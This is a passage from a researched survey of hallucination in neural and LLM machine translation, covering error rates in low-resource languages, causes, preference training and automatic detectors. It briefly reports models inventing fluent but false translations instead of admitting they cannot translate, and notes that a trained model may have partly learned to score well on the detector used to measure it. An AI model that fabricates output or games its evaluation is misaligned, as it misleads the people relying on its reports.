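The largest system never hallucinated in the ten high-resource directions, but it hallucinated in an average of 11 per cent of translations in the 16 low-resource ones. The medians are much lower than the means, so a few directions must have had extremely high rates while most had rates of a few per cent or less. An average rate for "low-resource languages" is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for any particular language.

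The systems hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it. For the medium M2M system, the average rates were 4.1 and 2.3 per cent respectively. Rates could be higher still between two languages other than English if the training data contained few or no examples of the pair. The same system hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu. *Unraveling the Token Dynamics of Large Language Models for Machine Translation* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) found a milder form of this problem in newer models. Across 15 LLMs and 22 language pairs, automatic quality scores were consistently lower for pairs that did not centre on English.

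In mid- and high-resource languages, the M2M systems' hallucinations were mostly repetition, which readers can see. In low-resource languages, a larger share were detached from the source. In the GDELT Project's tests, an open neural system translated a Marathi text about strikers and the UN Human Rights Office in Colombia as a fluent English sentence about children who grow up to serve at a branch office of Jehovah's Witnesses.

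SMaLL100 shows that scarce data need not lead to so much hallucination. Its developers trained it on the same number of sentence pairs for each translation direction, so that languages with more data did not dominate, and gave it a much smaller decoder. It hallucinated far less than the larger systems in low-resource languages, but its translations were not necessarily better overall, since a translation can stay close to the source and still be bad.

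Guerreiro and colleagues also sent each hallucinated sentence to a second system. Other M2M models often failed on it too, especially when the first hallucination was detached, as might be expected of models trained on the same data. NLLB-200 and ChatGPT, which were trained on different data, gave much better translations. A user who doubts a translation is therefore better served by a second one from an unrelated system.

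The March 2023 version of ChatGPT failed differently from the other systems. The researchers did not measure its hallucination rate on ordinary text, but they did test it on sentences with small errors. It produced text in the wrong language, added material, or failed to translate. Once it replied that there was no way to translate an English sentence into Vietnamese. In the vast majority of cases, trying again produced a proper translation.

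Medical text did not increase hallucination. In low-resource languages, the small M2M system hallucinated on 7.8 per cent of Wikipedia sentences and 6.3 per cent of sentences about COVID-19. The earlier systems trained only on medical text had hallucinated far more when the subject was unfamiliar, but M2M-100 was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, which would have covered most subjects. In a system trained that broadly, hallucination seems to depend more on the language than on the topic.

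### Pandemic information in 36 languages

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used 2,100 sentences from the same COVID-19 collection, TICO-19, to test Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of these are small, cheap models, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the GPT-5.4 models, so the results don't show the best that LLMs could do in 2026.

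The researchers called a system usable for a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, a similar score that also counts matching sequences of letters. A system that reached only one threshold was "borderline". Both thresholds come from rules of thumb, so they checked them by having four people rate samples of English output from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 meant the translation would convey the necessary information in a crisis, perhaps with some checking. An average rating of 3 corresponded to about 23.5 BLEU and 45.1 chrF++, which suggests that the BLEU threshold was a little strict.

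By this standard, each of the nine most widely used languages had at least one system that was usable in both directions. The results were much worse for the 19 languages that aid organisations had identified as priorities. About half had a usable system for translation into English, so a health agency could read many of the messages it received. Only Khmer and Lingala had one for translation out of English, so the agency could rarely rely on a machine to reply.

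The human ratings are the study's closest measure of a hallucination rate. A rating of 1 meant a critical error, which could be a hallucination, a misleading mistranslation, an insult or text in the wrong language.

| Translation into English from | System | Critical errors | Rated 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Microsoft | 0–2% | 95–100% |
| Hindi | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0–2% | 98–100% |
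| Lingala | Microsoft | 7% | 76% |
| Lingala | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7% | 81% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya | Microsoft | 11% | 66% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7% | 85% |
| Dinka | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38–60% | 19–33% |

The ranges for Hindi and Dinka show how the four raters differed on the same 42 sentences. The samples are small, and the raters compared the output with a human English version without seeing the source. But the difference between the Hindi and Dinka results is far too large for these limitations to explain.

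The figures can also go out of date quickly. Google's chrF++ score for Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026. An aid worker who tested the service in 2023 could not have relied on the result in 2025.

### Do systems that always answer give usable translations?

Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, was one of the three most difficult languages in the study, along with Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. Microsoft offered none of them. The other systems responded very differently, as these chrF++ scores for translation into English show. To count as usable, output needed at least 45 on chrF++ and 30 on BLEU.

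| System | Dinka | Kanuri | Nigerian Fulfulde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 33.6 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7 | 32.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.7 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.5 | 23.5 | 27.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Refused 62% | Refused 35% | Refused 18% |

None of these systems was usable for any of the three languages. Google came closest, with borderline results for Kanuri and Fulfulde. In the other direction, no system scored above 30 on chrF++ or above 6 on BLEU. Gemini returned nothing for 55 per cent of the sentences it was given to translate into Dinka and 79 per cent of those into Kanuri.

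In one refusal, Claude wrote that it had no reliable knowledge of Dinka, even though the prompt had told it to give no explanations. But it still attempted 38 per cent of the Dinka sentences.

GPT-5.4-mini was the only LLM that Bansal and colleagues counted as supporting all 36 languages in both directions. They counted a direction as supported if the model seldom returned blank output, a refusal, text in the wrong language or repeated strings. They did not count fluent invented text as a failure. GPT-5.4-mini's translations into Dinka scored 3.0 on BLEU, and the usual guidance describes scores below 10 as "almost useless". A list of supported languages can therefore make systems that invent text look more capable than systems that refuse when they can't translate.

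OpenAI's content filter withheld 28 per cent of GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka and 34 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's, often because it wrongly classed ordinary health information as something like hate speech. The researchers could not tell whether the filter misjudged the language or reacted to offensive text the model invented. Excluding the withheld sentences raised both models' chrF++ scores for Dinka to about 27, which is still far from usable.

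Bansal and colleagues also read some of the LLMs' English output. They did not count the hallucinations, but found them throughout the Dinka and Kanuri translations. The medical conversations were especially bad, and in many cases a model had invented its output for the whole set. Some examples:

| System and source language | Meaning of the original | English output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Kanuri | Extra surveillance powers need an expiry date. | "The people have ten fingers and ten toes", followed by a remark about counting them |
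| GPT-4o, Nigerian Fulfulde | You have a fever. | "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kanuri | Panama requires face masks outdoors. | A sentence about the Panama Papers and tax evasion |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Dinka | The World Health Organization does not recommend coveralls. | A claim that the organisation has not yet approved masks against COVID-19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Nigerian Fulfulde | There are several common ways to measure mortality. | "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." |

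A health worker would probably realise that the translation about fingers and toes was wrong. The last two are more dangerous because they are on the right subject and resemble things people really said during the pandemic. They may be severe mistranslations rather than hallucinations in the narrow sense, since parts of the original survive, but that distinction would not help someone reading the translation.

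Serious errors also occurred in languages with better scores. In one Lingala sentence, Pakistan said that it would not evacuate its citizens from China. Gemini translated this into English as Pakistan launching a person into space with China.

### The newest models

There appears to be no published hallucination rate for the leading models of late 2026. *Hy-MT3*, which appeared in November, does at least compare their overall quality in larger and smaller languages. Its main score, TransRubric, runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of two LLM judges, which compare each output with a human translation. These are the scores for Wikipedia sentences into and out of English:

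| System | 33 mostly larger languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Hy-MT2-30B-A3B | 92.1 | 67.8 |
| Hy-MT2-1.8B | 82.8 | 26.9 |

On this test, the three leading LLMs now score almost as well in smaller languages as in larger ones. A model that hallucinated in 11 per cent of its translations could hardly score 94, so the high average rates of 2023 probably no longer apply to the best systems. They may well still apply to small models that people run on their own devices. The score of Hy-MT2-1.8B, a 2026 model, collapsed in languages that its makers had not trained it to cover.

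The scores are averages over 64 languages, so they can hide a few in which a system fails badly, as the means and medians from 2023 showed. The Wikipedia sentences have also been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

The judges are another source of doubt. One of the two was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which in its reasoning mode also ranked first as a translator in both columns' tests. Zouhar and colleagues found that most LLMs favour their own translations when acting as general judges. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages, including Tibetan and Uyghur, *Hy-MT3* reports a TransRubric score of 92.1 for GPT-6.1-Sol, but only 71.8 on a different LLM-based score. On the 33 larger languages, the same two scores differed by no more than about three points. Automatic judges thus disagree most about some of the languages in which people would most need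 to know whether a translation is reliable.

Human judgements would help settle this. WMT (2026), an annual translation competition, planned to have people evaluate all the systems entered, except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to eliminate the weaker ones.

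## Why does a model write fluent text instead of stopping?

A translation system learns to predict the next word almost entirely from finished translations, which contain hardly any examples of a translator giving up. This helps explain why the system keeps writing when it cannot interpret the input, but not why it would write about friendly hotel staff when the source is about mobile phones. Researchers have proposed several causes for that, and the evidence suggests that more than one contributes.

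### How the first words settle the rest

The probability that a model gives to a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where each one depends on the source x and the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁…y_{T−1})

The last token, y_T, is the end marker. Suppose a system trained mostly on hotel reviews receives a German sentence meaning "We found him". The table compares two possible outputs, first for a clear source and then for one so garbled that the system can extract little information from it. All the numbers are made up.

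| Output | Clear source | Garbled source |
|---|---|---|
| We / found / him / [end] | 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.30 | 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.00012 |
| Breakfast / was / excellent / [end] | 0.001 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.00016 | 0.04 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.009 |

With a clear source, "Breakfast" is so unlikely as a first word that the second output is effectively ruled out. With a garbled source, "We" is still slightly more likely than "Breakfast". But "found" and "him" are hard to predict without the German, while "was" and "excellent" are easy to predict from the English words before them. As a result, the invented sentence is about 75 times as probable as the correct one.

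A system that always took the most probable next word would start with "We" here and probably continue with whatever follows "We" in hotel reviews, such as "had a lovely stay". Either way, the system only compares possible outputs with each other. The total of 0.009 is far below the 0.30 for the clear source, but no rule makes the system stop when the total is low. To write nothing, it would have to choose the end marker as its first token, and training pairs hardly ever have an empty translation.

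In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich found much the same pattern in a real German–English system trained on medical text. For sentences from other fields, they recorded the probability the system gave to each word of the human translation and to each word of an unrelated sentence of the same length from the medical test set. The human translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a wrong start would barely lower the probability of the words that followed.

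When the source was medical, the system favoured the correct first words much more strongly, so a wrong start was unlikely. This fits the large gap between its hallucination rates on familiar and unfamiliar text.

The example also suggests that a wider search could cause more hallucinations, because an invented sentence with a poor first word survives only if the system keeps several candidates. In Wang and Sennrich's tests on unfamiliar text, one version of their system hallucinated in 27 per cent of translations when it kept one candidate, 33 per cent when it kept four and 39 per cent when it kept fifty. But Lee's team had found that a wider search reduced hallucinations when they inserted extra words into the source.

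### Training on correct beginnings

Why would a system trust a bad beginning? One answer is that it has never had to deal with one. Standard training minimises this quantity over all the human translations in the training data:

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})

During training, the earlier words y₁…y_{t−1} always come from the human translation, so the model learns to continue correct text. In use, it has to continue its own output, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

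Wang and Sennrich tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination by giving their systems further training with a method that avoids this bias, called minimum risk training. The model writes several translations of each source sentence, and the training makes those that overlap most with the human version more probable. On unfamiliar text, hallucinations fell from 33 to 26 per cent in one system and from 35 to 29 per cent in another. Exposure bias is therefore part of the cause, but most of the hallucinations remained after this training. The extra training did not consistently improve scores on familiar text, so testing only on such text would not have revealed the benefit.

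Two of their examples show what changed:

| German source | Meaning | Standard training | After minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wir haben ihn gefunden. | We have found him. | Do not pass it. | We have found it. |
| So höre nicht auf die Ableugner. | So do not listen to the deniers. | Do not drive or use machines. | Do not apply to dleugner. |

An annotator rated the last output less fluent than the hallucination it replaced. Wang and Sennrich still preferred it because it at least attempts to translate the source. It also fails more gracefully, since a reader who sees "dleugner" can tell that something has gone wrong and roughly where.

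### Does the model ignore the source?

A related explanation is that a hallucinating model relies too little on the source and too much on the words it has already generated. Voita and colleagues tested this by giving their English–French model the beginning of an unrelated French sentence and having it predict the next word. The source's share in the prediction dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long.

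They also found that the source's share was highest in a model that had undergone minimum risk training. It rose, too, when they replaced 10 per cent of the words on the French side of the training data with random ones, which made the earlier words a less reliable guide. Models trained on more data generally relied more on the source, which may be one reason hallucination is more common in languages with little training text.

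However, the researchers had forced these unrelated beginnings on the model. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues repeated the measurement on hallucinations that a model had produced by itself. They made small changes to English sentences and collected 2,200 cases in which an acceptable Chinese translation turned into an unrelated one. The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, so the simple version of the explanation is wrong, at least for this system.

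The difference was in how the model used the source. In a good translation, the source words that matter most change as the output progresses, whereas in the hallucinations a few source words, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, dominated throughout. The marker at the end of the source contributed 10.8 per cent of the source's share in hallucinations and 11.2 per cent in good translations, which also contradicts an older suggestion that hallucinating models rely too heavily on that marker.

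Xu and colleagues describe these patterns as symptoms, and their data cannot show whether fixation on a few words causes a hallucination or only accompanies it. But such fixation would produce the kind of output that Bansal and colleagues found in Dinka and Kanuri, where a few hallucinations were built around one key word from the source. The sentence about Panama's face masks that became one about the Panama Papers looks like an example. Many of the other hallucinations had religious themes. Religious texts make up much of the translated material in some small languages, so a model may well draw on them when it has little other information to use.

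### Memorised sentences

The training data can also cause hallucinations more directly. Raunak and colleagues suspected that a model is most fragile on sentences it has memorised. To find such sentences, they trained ten German–English models, each on a different random selection from 160,000 sentence pairs. A pair's memorisation value is the average score on that sentence from the models trained on the pair, minus the average score from the models that were not. A high value means the models could translate the sentence only if they had seen it.

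They then inserted common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others chosen at random. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the random ones.

The size of the effect depends on the score used to measure memorisation. The figures above come from a score based on matching sequences of letters. BLEU gave 42 sentences against 2, and a strict test of whether the whole output matched the human translation gave only 8 against 4. The strict test ignores near matches, so the other two results are probably more informative.

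Many of the memorised sentences were odd, such as *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam*, which the human translator had rendered as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". The model may have stored an answer for each exact sentence without learning how its words translate, which would explain why a small change made it fail. However, the experiment used sentences from the training data, so it provides little evidence of how often new input would trigger the same failure.

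### Mismatched training pairs

Developers collect much of their training text automatically from the web, and some of the resulting pairs are unrelated sentences. Raunak and colleagues tested the effect of such pairs by adding 21,000 of them to 160,000 good ones, in four patterns. The table shows how each model then translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future. The model trained without these pairs translated it well.

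| Added pairs | Example output | Result on 21 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong translation | "the us, in particular, is not alone." | 7 hallucinations, none repetitive |
| 21 wrong translations, each attached to 1,000 different sources | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." | 9 hallucinations, 8 copied word for word from the training data |
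| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | "… in the past two decades, but the world has been in the past." | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | "that is what she said." | The model reproduced the wrong translations exactly |

The four patterns are extreme. The last two models had seen the test sentences during training, paired with wrong translations. The hallucinations of the first two models are more worrying because those sentences were new to them. In the other direction, from English into German, all the models except the last hallucinated less often, but the third pattern again produced the most repetition.

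The second pattern may explain why the system that Guerreiro and colleagues studied translated several unrelated German sentences as the same sentence about friendly and helpful staff. Automatically collected text could easily pair a stock phrase from hotel websites with many different source sentences. This is only a guess about that system, but it would explain both the fluency and the exact repetition, since the system would be reproducing a sentence that a person wrote.

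The problem did not show up in ordinary quality scores. On the standard German–English test, the model without added noise scored 33.65 BLEU, and the four noisy models scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A developer who checked only this score would have had no reason to clean the data.

Bad pairs can also spread from one system to the next. Developers often use a translation model to produce synthetic training text for another model, either by translating text back into the source language (back-translation) or by having a small model imitate a larger one (distillation). When Raunak and colleagues used the model from the second pattern for distillation, they automatically estimated 688 hallucinations in the new training data, compared with 120 for the model without added noise. Their method mainly detects sentences that recur as translations of different sources, so it probably missed many other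 hallucinations.

Distillation does not have to make hallucination worse. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained the small model on several translations of each sentence instead of one, so that it was trained to continue a wider range of beginnings. This reduced hallucinations for most language pairs. English–Bambara was an exception when the extra translations came from the usual search for the most probable outputs, because the larger model was so weak in Bambara that the search had to include some very poor translations.

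### When an LLM does not start translating

LLM translators share some of these weaknesses and can also fail to follow the instruction to translate. A model may instead continue the source text, edit it or answer it, because all of these are plausible continuations of the prompt. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to find what makes it start translating.

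They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a much larger set of "features", of which only a few are active at a time. The search had three steps:

1. Run the model on 98 English–Chinese translation prompts and keep the features that are active in at least 60 per cent of them. This left 1,004.
2. Force each feature to a high value and record how this changes the model's internal state.
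3. Keep only features that push the state in nearly the same direction every time. This left 45.

Wu and colleagues then doubled the strength of one of these features while the model translated new sentences, and used another LLM to judge the results:

| Translation from English into | Failure rate, normal | Failure rate, feature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
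| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

Switching off such features in one layer raised the failure rate for Chinese by 48 percentage points, so the features influence the failures rather than just occurring alongside them. Because the researchers had found these features using only Chinese, the features evidently have more to do with the task than with a particular language.

Doubling the feature also made the model more likely to introduce its output with a label such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the frequency of such labels rose from 46 to 77 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the feature commits the model to the task from the start. As in the breakfast example, the first few tokens largely determine what follows, but here a good beginning keeps the model on the task.

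The failures the paper calls hallucinations include empty outputs, text in the wrong language and untranslated text. The feature explains why a small model sometimes does not translate at all, but not why a model that has started translating would invent a fact. Using the feature to choose training examples worked well for Gemma models but gave no advantage in a larger LLaMA model from Meta.

Other LLM failures begin as real translations and then depart from the source. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) points out that unrelated material in LLM output may be only partly detached from the source. A model's failure to start translating cannot explain these cases.

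### Does scoring reward guessing?

The explanations so far concern the model's inner workings and its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds one about incentives. The argument has two parts and applies to language models in general.

The first part covers pre-training, in which a model learns to match the patterns of a large body of text. It proves that a model will make some errors if it matches them well, even if the text contains none. The clearest case is facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

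The second part explains why the errors persist after later training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is always at least as good. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

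One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the test instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the average score for answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure would score higher on average by abstaining.

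None of the ten benchmarks tests translation, but the first part of the argument fits names, idioms and new words quite well. A system can't work out *The Catcher in the Rye* from the Italian title *Il giovane Holden*, just as it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. Most of a normal sentence is different, because the source contains the information needed to translate it, and that information follows patterns a model can learn.

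The second part needs more adjustment, because translation scores usually give partial credit. In a constructed example, a system translates nine words of a ten-word sentence correctly and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing the unknown tenth. If the score is the share of correct words, the system gets 0.90 for marking a gap and an average of 0.92 for guessing. The incentive to guess remains but is much smaller than in an all-or-nothing test, where a gap would score 0 and a guess would average 0.20.

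Some translation scoring encourages guessing even more than the all-or-nothing scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The NEO-BENCH study of new words ranked copying an English word as a more serious error than mistranslating it. A guess that is certain to be wrong therefore ranks above a copy, whereas all-or-nothing scoring would treat the two equally.

The training text is a larger difference. The theory of Kalai and colleagues allows for training data in which some of the answers are "I don't know", and a model that matched such data would give that answer about as often. Reference translations almost never contain it. Professional translators who meet a word they cannot interpret look it up or ask the client, and only the finished version reaches the training data. A neural translation system has therefore had almost no chance to learn to abstain, and changing the tests alone would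 not teach it to. LLMs have been trained on many sentences in which people admit ignorance, and at least one will answer that it does not know Dinka. The effect of scoring is therefore a more realistic concern for LLMs.

Evidence also suggests that the tendency to answer regardless begins before any scoring. *H-Neurons* (2025) links hallucination in general language models to neurons that encode a tendency to comply, even at the expense of accuracy. These neurons emerge in pre-training and persist through later training on instructions. A model told to translate would comply by producing a translation, even an inaccurate one.

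The incentive argument also explains guesses at unknown words better than it explains detached hallucinations. Scoring rewards guesses like "parasol" for *Frumsel* because they might be right. But a sentence about hotel staff cannot be the correct translation of a line about mobile phones, and almost any score would penalise it. The explanations based on earlier words and faulty training data are therefore still needed for detached hallucinations.

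### What preference training can change

If training causes much of the problem, different training might reduce it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes recent proposals to train general language models with reinforcement learning that penalises hallucination directly or rewards truthfulness. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) applied preference optimisation to translation in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*. This method trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other.

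They worked with ALMA-7B-R, an LLM already tuned for translation, and built their training data without human annotators:

1. Have the model translate between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages.
2. Pick out likely hallucinations with an automatic detector that compares the meaning of source and translation.
3. For each of these, have the model write 40 new translations and choose the one closest in meaning to the source.
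4. Keep the pair if the new translation passes the detector.

This produced between 671 pairs for German and 8,349 for Chinese. For a source x with a good translation y⁺ and a hallucinated one y⁻, the basic training objective was to minimise:

−log P(y⁺ | x) − log σ(β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the second term responds to the ratio. The first term raises the probability of the good translation, as ordinary training does. The second widens the gap between that probability and the hallucination's, which ordinary training never does because it contains no bad examples.

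Across the five languages, the average hallucination rate fell by 96 per cent, from 0.127 to 0.005 per cent, or from about 1 in 800 sentences to 1 in 20,000. In French, Italian and Spanish, for which the researchers had made no pairs, the rate fell by 89 per cent. Overall quality dropped by one COMET point at first, but only by 0.2 points when they mixed in the general preference data originally used to train the model.

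Both terms were necessary. The rate fell to 0.078 per cent with only the first, but rose to 3.6 per cent with only the second, almost entirely because the model failed in Russian.

The 96 per cent figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat. Tang and colleagues used the same detector to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to score well on the detector. With a less strict definition of hallucination, the reduction was about 75 per cent. A separate check for repeated phrases confirmed that the improvement was real. But 58 to 86 per cent of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, were repetitive, so much of the gain may be in failures that readers would have noticed anyway.

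A system that hallucinates less does not necessarily signal its uncertainty more often, either. In every training pair, the preferred output was another complete translation, never a copied word, a marked gap or a statement that the text was unclear. The training taught the model to replace a bad translation with a better one, but gave it no example of what to do when it has no better one. Users of the improved model will see fewer hallucinations, but will get no more help recognising those that remain.

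The fourth step even removed the examples that could have taught the model to say when it cannot translate. For 231 of the 16,843 suspected hallucinations, the chosen alternative also failed the detector, so the researchers dropped the sentence. The model presumably could not translate some of these sentences, and saying so would have been the best available answer.

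## Can a system tell that its own translation is unreliable?

A system often can, but mainly when the translation is badly wrong. In widely used languages, several automatic detectors can identify translations that have nothing to do with their source. They are much worse at catching a fluent translation that stays on topic but adds one false detail. Because hallucinations are rare in ordinary text, even a good detector mostly flags translations that are fine.

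### What a detector can measure

A detector gives each translation a score and flags those beyond a chosen threshold. The simplest score is the sequence log-probability, which is the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own output. For a source x and an output of L tokens, it is:

(1/L) × Σ log P(y_k | x, y₁…y_{k−1})

Dividing by L stops length alone from lowering a sentence's score. In the earlier made-up example, the correct "We found him" scores −0.30 when the source is clear, while the invented "Breakfast was excellent" scores −1.18 when the source is garbled. The invented sentence reads just as well, but the model generated it with less confidence.

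The main alternatives measure other things and need other resources:

| Signal | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | The model's confidence in its own words | The probability of each output token |
| Disagreement between samples | How much repeated translations of one sentence differ | Several runs of the model |
| Source contribution | How far each output word depends on the source | Full access to the model |
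| Attention patterns | Whether attention is spread over the source in the usual way | Full access to the model, sometimes with a store of good translations |
| Sentence similarity | Whether source and translation mean roughly the same | A second model that covers both languages |
| Trained quality estimation | The rating a person would probably give | A second model trained on human ratings |
| LLM as judge | Whether an LLM finds errors when asked to look for them | An LLM that knows both languages |

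Researchers often get repeated samples by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. A similarity model turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers and compares the lists. The closely related entailment model estimates whether one sentence follows logically from the other.

### How good is the model's own confidence?

Later work builds on the comparison of detectors by Guerreiro and colleagues, which supplied the examples of friendly hotel staff. For each detection method, they took the 250 worst-scoring of about 1.3 million German–English translations and another 250 from roughly the worst 5,000. Translators judged the resulting 3,415 translations and found that 294, or 9 per cent, were hallucinations. Another 60 per cent were correct, although at least one detector had scored each of them poorly.

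Log-probability was the best detector that did not need a human translation for comparison, and it did about as well as COMET, which does need one. This was surprising because several of the other methods had been designed specifically to find hallucinations, while log-probability is a by-product of translating.

COMET-QE, a trained quality estimator, was bad at detecting hallucinations. Most of the translations it flagged contained errors, but few were hallucinations, and it missed almost all the fully detached ones. Keeping only the translations flagged by both log-probability and COMET-QE would have lost nearly 80 per cent of the hallucinations. The researchers suggest that such programs are trained on too few terrible translations to learn how to rank them.

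At best, simple rules were precise but missed many hallucinations. One that looked for repeated phrases found 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations and raised no false alarms. Another flagged translations in which the decoder's attention went mostly to the marker at the end of the source. This pattern had long been thought to be a symptom of hallucination, but almost all the translations it flagged were correct.

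The translators saw only outputs that at least one of the methods had flagged, so the counts exclude any hallucination that every method missed.

### Fully detached hallucinations are the easy case

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested source contribution on the same translations. When each detector's threshold was set to catch 90 per cent of the fully detached hallucinations, 31 per cent of the flags from log-probability were correct, compared with 67 per cent for source contribution and 70 per cent for LaBSE, a sentence-similarity model. For hallucinations of all types, the figures were only 14, 13 and 26 per cent respectively.

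Source contribution succeeded as a detector, even though the source's share was slightly higher in hallucinations in English–Chinese translation. The English–Chinese hallucinations came from deliberately altered sentences and a different system, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Given the English–Chinese result, the detector in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* uses the distribution of contributions instead of their total. It outperformed quality-estimation classifiers in both English–Chinese and German–English.

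Attention can also work better if one drops the assumption about the end marker. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, treat the problem as finding anomalies:

1. Average the attention that each source token receives over the whole translation. This gives one distribution over the source.
2. Measure how far this distribution is from an even spread. If it is extremely far, flag the translation.
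3. Otherwise, compare it with the distributions from good translations of similar length, and average the distances to the four nearest.

If each distribution were a pile of earth, the distance would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. The set of good translations held 250,000 examples, chosen by COMET score.

The paper also reports results for each type of hallucination. The table shows the percentage of other translations that a detector wrongly flagged when it was set to catch 90 per cent of that type, so lower is better.

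| Detector | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 4.6% | 73.0% | 65.4% |
| Attention (optimal transport) | 3.6% | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| LaBSE (similarity) | 0.5% | 50.3% | 28.9% |
| COMETKiwi (quality estimation) | 33.7% | 23.8% | 43.0% |

These rates come from a collection of suspicious translations, so false alarms would be less common in ordinary text. The differences between the columns are still informative. Most detectors easily separate fully detached output from the rest, but none easily separates strongly detached output.

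LaBSE may be good at detecting unrelated outputs because it was trained on a similar task, picking the true translation of a sentence from a set of false ones. It often misses oscillation because repetition does not change the overall meaning much.

### Results in other languages

All these figures are for German–English. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tests whether they hold for other language pairs, using translations from a small version of NLLB-200 in 18 directions. Professional translators marked the hallucinations and omissions. The languages included Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, which have little training text.

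In one hallucination that reads almost like a warning, the system translated a German fragment about verified documents as "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying."

The main measure was the share of translation pairs that a detector ranked in the right order of severity, where guessing gives about 0.5. The best score for hallucinations was 0.89 in the high-resource directions and 0.79 in the low-resource ones. The attention detector scored close to chance. An entailment model that had done well on German did little better than chance in low-resource languages, presumably because it was trained on too little text in them. Log-probability was the most stable of the older methods. The best overall was BLASER 2.0-QE, a quality estimator that, according to Dale and colleagues, covers many more languages.

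They also adapted source contribution to find omissions, by measuring how much the model used each source word instead of how much each output word depended on the source. This detected omissions better than any other method, though omissions were harder to detect than hallucinations.

Research outside translation offers some encouragement for low-resource languages. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found that when LLMs moved from English to languages such as Bengali, their task accuracy often fell several times as much as the accuracy of hallucination detectors. They suggest that the models' internal workings still carry signs of uncertainty. However, the detectors did not transfer well to a language they had not been trained on.

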